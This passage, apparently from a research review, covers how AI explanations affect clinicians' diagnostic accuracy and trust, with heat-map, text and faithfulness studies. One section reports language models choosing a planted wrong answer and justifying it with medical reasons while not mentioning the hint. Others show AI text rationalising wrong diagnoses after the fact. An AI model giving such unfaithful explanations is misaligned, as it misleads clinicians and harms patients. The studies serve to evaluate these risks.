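The physicians' low initial accuracy makes this conclusion less certain. If they were right about 11.5% of the time on the photographs that the classifier got wrong, their accuracy could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy. The lay participants started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

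Xu and colleagues partly addressed the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed anyone who was never right when the classifier was wrong as "deferential", and found more such people among the students. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge, because someone who knows little dermatology will rarely be right on those photographs even without the classifier's influence.

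One clear benefit of text was that physicians had a better idea of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without any help. But the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when physicians saw the prediction and text before making their own diagnosis than when they made their own diagnosis first.

Xu and colleagues chose photographs based on whether the classifier was right, not whether the photographs were unfamiliar to it. But they noticed that it struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features, so some of its wrong predictions were probably on edge cases.

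### When the diagnosing model writes the text

An earlier study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), compared text with heat maps on chest x-rays. The researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read x-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 with each of four kinds of help: the model's suggested finding alone, the finding with a heat map, the finding with text, and the finding with both. The researchers chose the images so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

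Here the same model, trained on sentences from real radiology reports, made the diagnosis and wrote the text. But it picked the diagnosis first and then wrote text to match, so its explanation was also a justification after the fact. Its role differed from GPT-4V's mainly in that the text and the diagnosis drew on the same internal representation of the image.

Across all the images, the four kinds of help led to similar accuracy. On images where the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw text alone were about 6 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7 points less accurate than those who saw both. Text also made participants more willing to accept correct suggestions that came with poor explanations.

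Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation could rate well even if the diagnosis was wrong, for example by describing a shadow on the lung accurately but naming the wrong cause. Text explanations misled participants most when they were rated relatively highly but the model's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model if they saw text than if they saw no explanation. In one example, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and its well-rated explanations led participants to agree.

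In another example, the model wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poorly rated explanations helped participants spot the mistake. Heat maps were better than text at helping people separate right suggestions from wrong ones in this way. But participants ranked the text version first and the heat-map version last, behind even the version with no explanation. They also thought the heat-map version was 17% less accurate than the text version, although both used the same classifier.

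So the participants preferred the type of explanation that was most likely to mislead them. A hospital that chose a tool by asking its doctors which type they liked would probably choose one that gives written explanations.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no help. The other radiologists saw either a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation, all generated by GPT-4.

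Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the radiologists could better check the model's reasoning.

The details support this only in part. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and 75% when it answered briefly, so some of the gain came from better advice. The researchers still found a benefit after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But the step-by-step explanation made no significant difference in the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

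The step-by-step explanation also didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. They followed 30.4% of them when given that explanation and 30.6% when given a brief answer whose reasons were also wrong. Both figures are far below those for the ranked list, but each comes from at most five cases with a wrong diagnosis.

The step-by-step text may not show how GPT-4 reached its answer either. In the paper's example, the text names metastatic eye cancer in its first sentence and gives the supporting findings afterwards. A model that writes in that order has reached its diagnosis before it writes any reasons.

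Differences in expertise may explain why text misled participants in one study but not in the other. Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited non-specialists, while Spitzer and colleagues recruited radiologists. But the studies also used different models, cases and kinds of text, so it's hard to be sure. Neither study selected cases for being unfamiliar to the model.

### Does the stated reasoning produce the answer?

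When the model that makes the diagnosis also writes the explanation, the explanation could in principle be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by removing a stated reason from the case and asking the model again. If the answer stays the same, that reason may not have affected the diagnosis.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. These were leading models in 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. Each model gave its answer and its reasoning, and the researchers then blanked out the part of the question that each reasoning step referred to, one step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

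This doesn't mean that the other 90% of the steps were false. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the lungs and a shadow on the x-ray. A model might use all four to diagnose pneumonia and still give the same diagnosis when any one is missing. Removing reasons one at a time would then make each look irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this problem but require far more runs of the model.

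In Afolabi and colleagues' study, removing steps lowered GPT-5's overall accuracy by 2 points and slightly lowered that of the other two models. They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would be strange if the steps mattered. However, this result compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. GPT-5 got only eight of the 100 questions wrong, so its share of corrected answers is based on just those eight.

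In their other main test, which had more worrying results, the researchers added a false hint to each question, such as "The correct answer is option B". The models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. When a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the hint probably produced the answer, and the explanation gave medical reasons instead.

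A false hint is much like the wrong label that the skin classifier gave GPT-4V. The result suggests that a newer model in GPT-4V's place might also justify many wrong diagnoses, even if the developers allowed it to reject the label.

One might expect stated reasons to be less faithful on harder cases, but Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found the opposite. They asked six mostly small or older models to answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and calculated

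$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{number of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect from the case changed its answer, but removing the small jaw and cleft palate did not. Three of the five concepts mattered, for a score of 0.60. The average score across all models and questions was 0.23.

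The score was 0.40 for wrong answers and 0.21 for right ones. It was also higher for harder questions, although only 23 questions counted as hard. Taken at face value, this means models depend more on their stated reasons when they answer wrongly or the question is harder.

Another explanation is that uncertain answers change easily, whatever is removed. Chrysostomou and Aletras found this in models tested on unfamiliar reviews by comparing the results with random removal. Bolla and colleagues instead compare each removal with the original answer, which matters because one of their models, OpenBioLLM, gave something other than its usual answer in about 27% of runs when they repeated the same question. Removing a cited concept changed its answer 28% of the time, so for this model the removals may have had no effect. For the other five models, removals changed the answer more often than repetition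 did, so at least some of their stated reasons probably mattered.

When models give the same answer, that doesn't show their reasons are sound either. Pairs of models in the same study gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. A doctor who gets the same diagnosis from a second model has learned little about why either model gave it.

All of these tests used exam questions rather than unfamiliar cases. Afolabi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bedi and others that came a little closer, by replacing the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell substantially for every model, which suggests that the models had partly relied on familiar patterns of question and answer. The experiment did not test whether the models' stated reasons were faithful.

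*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It names the work of Afolabi and colleagues as the closest existing test, but notes that it covers only multiple-choice questions. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a model's written reasons are not in themselves evidence of faithful reasoning. It adds that researchers have barely tested how well models that combine images and text perform when the data change.

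### Rare diseases and unseen diseases

Rare diseases might be a useful test of language models on unfamiliar cases. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined 15 studies covering 39,529 cases in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. On average, the models' first diagnosis was right 43.3% of the time. Most of the systems used older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so newer ones may well do better.

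Accuracy was 52% on one test collection, RareBench, and 22% on another, the Phenopacket Store, which has a much larger share of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. The collections also differ in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

But a language model's training data may include textbook chapters and case reports about a rare disease that most doctors never see, and may even include the test cases. Nguyen and colleagues found a risk of such leakage in 18 of the 19 results they combined. A good score on a rare disease may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would handle a disease that is missing from its training data.

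One system in the review, MINT, allows a more direct comparison. It is a small general language model trained further on rare diseases. Its first diagnosis was right 47.6% of the time for new patients with diseases included in that extra training, but only 7.0% of the time for patients with diseases left out of it. Even the diseases left out may not have been completely new to the model, since its original training could have covered them.

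Nguyen and colleagues recommend that developers hold back whole diseases from training, not just individual patients, and test the model on those diseases. The studies they reviewed measured diagnoses, not explanations, but a model that is wrong 93% of the time can still write a fluent argument for each diagnosis. Retrieving outside information helped somewhat, but a system that did this was still right only 13.8% of the time on the diseases that MINT had not trained on.

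## When do poor explanations cost a tool its clinicians' trust?

A well-written explanation can persuade a clinician to accept a wrong diagnosis. A senseless one might do the opposite and turn her against a tool that is usually right. The supposed sequence has five steps:

1. The clinician meets a hard or unusual case.
2. She looks at the explanation.
3. The explanation makes no clinical sense to her.
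4. She discounts the tool's advice on this patient.
5. She discounts its advice on later patients too, even when it is right.

Step 4 is often good for the patient, because tools tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar cases. Most of the harm would come from step 5. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, five of them unfamiliar to the tool. The tool is right for half of those five and for 90% of the other 95. The doctor on her own is right 80% of the time in both groups. If she always follows the tool, she makes 12 errors on average. Ignoring it for the five unfamiliar patients lowers the total to 10.5, but ignoring it for everyone raises it to 20.

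### Who looks at the explanation?

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on the early steps. It reports a test of AICare, a tool for kidney and pregnancy clinics, in three Chinese hospital departments. AICare predicts death within a year for people on long-term dialysis and premature birth for women carrying twins or more. Its screen shows a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of the most important inputs, a short recommendation from a language model and a comparison with other patients.

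Sixteen clinicians took part, 13 from nephrology and three from obstetrics. In a session of about an hour, each assessed ten real past patients, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same kind of records. Nine also gave interviews. The model hadn't trained on these patients, but their records came from the same datasets as its training data, so the patients were not out-of-distribution. The researchers deliberately included some wrong predictions.

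The researchers didn't tell the clinicians what had happened to the patients. A clinician could therefore distrust AICare because of what she saw on the screen, but she couldn't find out whether a prediction was correct, even when its explanation seemed strange.

Screen recordings of 12 participants suggest that experience affects step 2. Clinicians with more than five years' experience inspected points on the risk curve about 3.5 times as often as juniors, and paged through the list of inputs about twice as often. Only three of the 12 were juniors, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. If the gap is real, senior clinicians are more likely than juniors to notice a senseless explanation and lose trust, rather than miss it and follow the advice.

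Zhu and colleagues also report that senior clinicians checked the tool's reasoning mainly when a case was ambiguous. One obstetrician said the explanations helped her understand why the tool's prediction differed from her own. Both observations fit the first two steps, since clinicians seem to look most closely when a case is hard or they disagree with the tool.

### When a surprising explanation helps

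One kidney doctor usually paid most attention to albumin and potassium, but AICare gave more weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone, which helps control calcium. She said this "opened up my thinking" and that she would check the medical literature when she saw such a difference.

Other surprises made clinicians doubt the tool. A chief physician distrusted it when it gave priority to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where this contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that the model gave too much weight to uric acid. Another chief physician objected when the written recommendation flagged "digestive system disease" in a patient whose recorded value for it was zero, saying that "when the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it."

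Clinicians don't seem to have lost trust in the tool just because an explanation surprised them. The doctor who saw sodium near the top of the list had overlooked it out of habit and had no reason to think it was irrelevant, but the digestive disease contradicted the patient's record. Cystatin C is a harder case, because conventional knowledge can be incomplete and the paper doesn't say whether the model was wrong to use it.

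The digestive disease error may have started with an accurate calculation. AICare scores an input's importance from 0 to 1, apparently without showing whether the input raises or lowers the risk. The absence of digestive disease could score highly because it makes death less likely, and a language model given only the name and the score might then describe the disease as a danger. This is a guess, since Zhu and colleagues don't trace the cause. If it is right, a faithful attribution lost a doctor's trust because the language model worded it poorly.

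The interviews don't show how much trust the tool lost. Zhu and colleagues describe "catastrophic" drops, but they measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after all ten cases. The average score was 5.18 out of 7, and the hospital where the doctor complained about digestive disease had the highest average of the three groups, at 5.54. The study had no version of AICare without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered trust overall.

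Clinicians were more confident in their own assessments with AICare (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.29), but their accuracy may not have improved. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% among the only eight people for whom the researchers could compare it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A bad explanation and a rejected suggestion

The chest x-ray study by Kayser and colleagues gives some support for step 4, because poor explanations helped participants spot a wrong suggestion. But in the Australian intensive care study by Rahman and colleagues, most clinicians treated an alert as a reason to examine the patient, whatever they thought of the explanation.

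Clinicians can also accept part of a recommendation. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier study of a tool that suggested treatments for sepsis. Clinicians in that study weighed different parts of the tool's advice against their own judgment, rather than adopting or dismissing it outright. The researchers called this negotiation. A doctor who does this might ignore a tool's strange explanation and still use its risk score.

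### More confidence without more trust

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, tested whether good explanations build trust. Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images unaided, 65 with the model's prediction, and 65 with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the scan to parts of training images, so the clinician could see, for example, that the fetus resembled a 30-week fetus in the training data.

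| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The prediction clearly reduced the error. Adding the explanation significantly raised confidence, but the changes in error, agreement and trust could have been due to chance. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on trust. Measured trust fell, so the results don't suggest that explanations built trust.

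Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost trust because the explanations didn't match how those participants estimate age by eye. The reactions to AICare were similar, although here the mismatch is the researchers' hypothesis.

Participants responded to the explanations very differently, which the averages don't show. When explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Accuracy tended to improve among participants who found the explanations helpful and to fall among those who didn't. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit.

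Participants also became less willing to use such tools in their own practice. Their agreement that they would be comfortable doing so fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 after it. The explanations may not have caused the drop, because during the study participants also saw the predictions and spent a long time estimating age by eye, which sonographers don't normally do.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates. When they had explanations, they ignored better estimates more than twice as often as they followed worse ones.

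### What the reviews find

Larger studies have also found mixed effects of explanations on trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Ten of them measured the effect of explanations on trust or similar attitudes. Trust went up in four, down in three and didn't change in three. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

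In two of the three studies in which trust fell, it fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice, which is what a hospital should want. A rise in trust can be bad, since in some studies explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice only when it deserves acceptance.

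*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier review by Rosenbacke and others, which also found mixed effects. According to the review, explanations can raise trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant, but can have no effect or lower it when they are confusing, take too much effort to read or don't suit the task. This also describes the AICare interviews reasonably well, though it is partly circular, since it is close to saying that clinicians trust explanations they like.

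Few studies can follow the whole sequence. Only five of the 45 that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

### Does distrust spread to later patients?

Whether one bad explanation affects later decisions probably depends on what a clinician's trust is based on. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model reasons sensibly, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its track record or formal tests. A senseless explanation directly damages only intrinsic trust. A doctor who has seen the tool perform well for two years still has a reason to keep using it, unlike a first-time user, who can judge it only by the explanation.

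Their interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic also suggest that clinicians can distrust a tool for some uses and still rely on it for others. The psychologists tried a tool that estimates which of four problems, such as depression or social phobia, a patient should be treated for. Working with synthetic patient records, they first tried to make sense of its output, then considered the risks, and finally decided whether to rely on it under certain conditions. They were willing to use it for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, if it had safeguards such as a suicide warning. A clinician who sets such conditions might respond to a bad explanation by tightening them instead of abandoning the tool.

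Clinicians who treat people with HIV gave a similar account. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 16 staff in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The staff looked at a prototype that shows a patient's risk of treatment failure, with an explanation from LIME. They relied on familiar measurements to interpret the predictions, but considered a patient's social circumstances central to their own judgment of risk. An explanation made up mostly of laboratory results could therefore seem incomplete to them, even if it described the model correctly.

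Wu and colleagues conclude that trust is conditional and develops over time. But their prototype was a static mock-up with three patients, and the risk levels it showed weren't real predictions for those patients. Participants could describe how they would come to trust such a tool, but they couldn't see it succeed or fail.

There is better evidence that general distrust leads clinicians to reject advice. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who began with negative attitudes to AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations. In two others, sceptical participants accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. So if a bad explanation did create general distrust, clinicians would probably reject more of the advice that followed, even when it was sound. But these studies measured existing attitudes and didn't test whether an explanation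 had caused them.

Clinicians also ignore good advice for reasons unrelated to explanations. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the summary of an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and others, in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A hospital whose doctors override a good tool therefore can't assume that a poor explanation is the cause.

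### Trust after an error

Doctors don't necessarily lose trust when they see a tool fail repeatedly. The Russian news report *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Khusainov, 2026) describes two online experiments that Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system indicated whether each fictional patient was likely to be more or less sensitive to the drug. The doctor then decided whether to prescribe it and learned whether the patient recovered.

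The system's classification was wrong, and the doctors could have discovered this from the outcomes, but many kept following it. In one of the experiments, participants didn't notice that the drug had no effect.

The AICare doctors reacted much faster, perhaps because the evidence was easier to read. A doctor can quickly see that a patient's record doesn't include a digestive disease. Judging a drug requires comparing many outcomes, because patients can recover without treatment. Clinicians may therefore abandon a good tool over one absurd statement but keep trusting a bad one through repeated poor results. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

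Real clinics usually provide weaker feedback than the drug experiments did. A patient may go to another hospital, or the outcome may take a year to appear, as with AICare's predictions of death. The Danish psychologists wanted continuing evaluation data to maintain their trust, and this data would replace some of the missing feedback. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) suggests that people learn how far to trust a tool "through exposure rather than explanation".

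None of these studies shows whether trust recovers after a senseless explanation. To test this, researchers would have to show clinicians a senseless explanation, then a series of sound ones, and record their trust and decisions throughout. Zhu and colleagues plan to study how clinicians use AICare over longer periods. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics, where changes in trust would matter most.

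In one study in the review, telling clinicians how well the tool performed increased their trust, but in another, educating them about AI didn't. Performance figures might help restore trust after a bad explanation by strengthening extrinsic trust, but the review doesn't describe either attempt as a response to an error.

### The price of ignoring good advice

A large study of brain scans gives an idea of the harm step 5 could do. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The figures below come from *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which describes the version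 published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the other 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields. The advice was right for 80% of the scans. Ignoring correct advice lowered accuracy more than following incorrect advice did, and participants tended to ignore correct advice when they were very uncertain.

Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with this help. The gain comes from the advice and the annotations together, so the annotations account for only part of it.

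The study measured accuracy, confidence, reading time and how useful participants found the advice, but not trust. Participants may have rejected good advice because they were unsure of the scan rather than because they had lost trust in the tool. So the study shows the downside of ignoring advice, whatever the reason.

*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals doing six kinds of diagnostic task, including knee MRI and heart tracings. They gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

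These results depend on how often the tool is right. In a yes-or-no task such as finding a bleed, a clinician makes an error whenever she rejects correct advice or follows incorrect advice. The table gives her expected errors over 50 scans if she rejects 10% of correct advice and follows 30% of incorrect advice. The 80% rate matches the brain-scan study, but the other rates are invented.

| Share of advice that is right | Errors from rejecting correct advice | Errors from following incorrect advice |
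|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Suppose a clinician is three times as likely to accept bad advice as to reject good advice. If the tool is right 80% of the time, under-reliance still does more damage, because the tool gives four times as much good advice as bad. If the tool is right only half the time, as it might be on unfamiliar patients, over-reliance does three times as much damage as under-reliance.

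None of the studies described here specifically measured clinicians' trust in AI for types of patients missing from the training data. The AICare patients came from the same datasets as the training cases. Jackson and colleagues list four commonly studied influences on how clinicians use AI: their expertise, explanations, whether the advice is correct and their existing attitudes. The list doesn't include how closely the patient resembles the training data. A loss of trust that does harm on ordinary brain scans could protect patients on scans unlike the training data, if the clinician can tell which kind she is looking at.

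## Why do clinicians often follow wrong advice anyway?

Distrust of an AI tool protects patients only if clinicians act on it. In several experiments, clinicians kept following wrong advice even when the explanation exposed the fault or patients' outcomes contradicted the tool. These results are the main challenge to the idea that bad explanations make clinicians stop relying on a tool.

### Heat maps that pointed at the bones

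In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in *JAMA*. It is a useful benchmark for newer work because it was large and the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each model.

Researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to assess the causes of acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Each clinician read nine case descriptions, with symptoms, test results and a chest x-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be a cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat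 maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the three biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and a third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the x-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, with ordinary predictions for the other two diseases.

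According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the pneumonia predictions came from a model trained to predict age. Its heat maps revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The maps apparently described the model correctly, but they made no sense as evidence of pneumonia.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
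|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, and even that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps are very unlikely to have undone all of the harm, but they could have undone more than half of it or added to it.

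The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have, as one would expect if they followed models that predicted disease too often.

In the trial, the researchers built errors into predictions about common diseases, so it did not test unfamiliar cases. The harm does not seem limited to that trial, though. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a later study by the same group (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026), found that wrong predictions also cut treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%.

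### Why showing the flaw did not undo the harm

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flawed heat maps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. In the University of Michigan account, she suggests that a heat map can help only if the clinician understands what it shows. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

Clinicians may also be used to heat maps that look wrong. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers who interpret x-rays professionally disagreed with the AI's heat map 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly only 22.2% of the time. If almost half of all maps look wrong to trained readers, another such map gives them little reason to doubt the AI's advice.

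Another possible reason is that a heat map can show that a prediction is wrong without providing a better one. Suppose an 85-year-old is short of breath, the model predicts pneumonia and the map marks her ribs. The doctor now knows that the prediction is worthless, but the patient may still have pneumonia. At best, the doctor can ignore the prediction and reason as if she had never seen it. Clinicians in this trial were right 73% of the time when using their own judgment. This explanation is an inference from the trial's design, and the trial can't distinguish it from Jabbour's.

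Some people may not examine an explanation's content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. If that had been the main effect in the *JAMA* trial, heat maps should have made the biased models more harmful. Accuracy was slightly higher with the maps, so the trial does not support this mechanism, although its confidence interval is compatible with a small effect. Fluent generated text may be a stronger cue of competence than a heat map.

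### When the outcomes contradict the tool

In the two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 doctors (105 in the first and 118 in the second) decided whether to give an unproven drug for a fictional rare disease. The doctors saw no explanation, but they did see every patient's outcome, which should have been more useful.

Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but these labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

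Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

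The doctors' own decisions probably made the labels look right. At the average rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, because doctors gave the drug to fewer of them. A doctor who compared total recoveries would think the labels were correct. To catch the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

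In the second experiment, equal numbers of patients recovered in both groups. But the average doctor in the "high sensitivity" group would have seen about 16 treated patients recover, compared with 8 in the other group. To discover that the drug did nothing, doctors also had to look at the patients they hadn't treated.

The ratings fit this account. In both experiments, doctors who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients rated the drug as more effective for them, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.57. Vinas and colleagues point out that their design can't prove the number of doses caused the ratings.

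The researchers accept that following the system's labels could have been a sensible response to uncertainty. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody told them whether the system was experimental or had passed any tests. Uncertainty justifies their prescriptions better than their ratings, because each doctor had seen 60 outcomes by the time they gave the ratings.

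The experiments also can't show that AI advice is especially persuasive, since no group of doctors received the same labels from another source. Members of the public showed the same pattern in an earlier version that did not describe the labels as coming from an AI. The disease was unfamiliar to the doctors, but the experiments used no real model, so the patients were not outside any model's training distribution.

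### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their own estimate towards a figure they have seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. Participants first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate, example images that explained the model's reasoning, and markings on the cells it had detected.

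This experiment comes closer than the others described here to testing unfamiliar cases. The images came from several datasets, and the model made substantial errors on about half of them. The researchers attribute these errors to differences between the datasets.

Across all the images, the final estimates followed this pattern, where c is a constant:

$$\text{final} \approx c + 0.55 \times \text{own estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI estimate}$$

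Raising the AI's estimate by 20 points raises the pathologist's final estimate by about 9. A pathologist who would settle on 20% tumour cells if the AI's estimate were also 20% would settle on about 29% if it were 40%. The difference can matter for the patient, because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

Giving weight to a second opinion is often sensible, and the AI reduced the participants' average error. But it also led them to move towards its figure when that figure was worse than their own, though less strongly than when it was better.

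In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher than 7%. But some of these participants might have changed their minds on a second look even without the AI, and the study had no group that made both estimates unaided.

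Participants judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight they gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of wrong reversals was the same with and without the countdown (19 each), but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. Time pressure may therefore make over-reliance worse, but over-reliance also occurred without it. A countdown is also a poor imitation of time pressure in a clinic, which usually comes from the number of patients waiting.

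### Mistakes the clinician would have made anyway

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as an AI tool may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) distinguished these coincidences from cases where the doctor followed the AI. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. The AI listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them.

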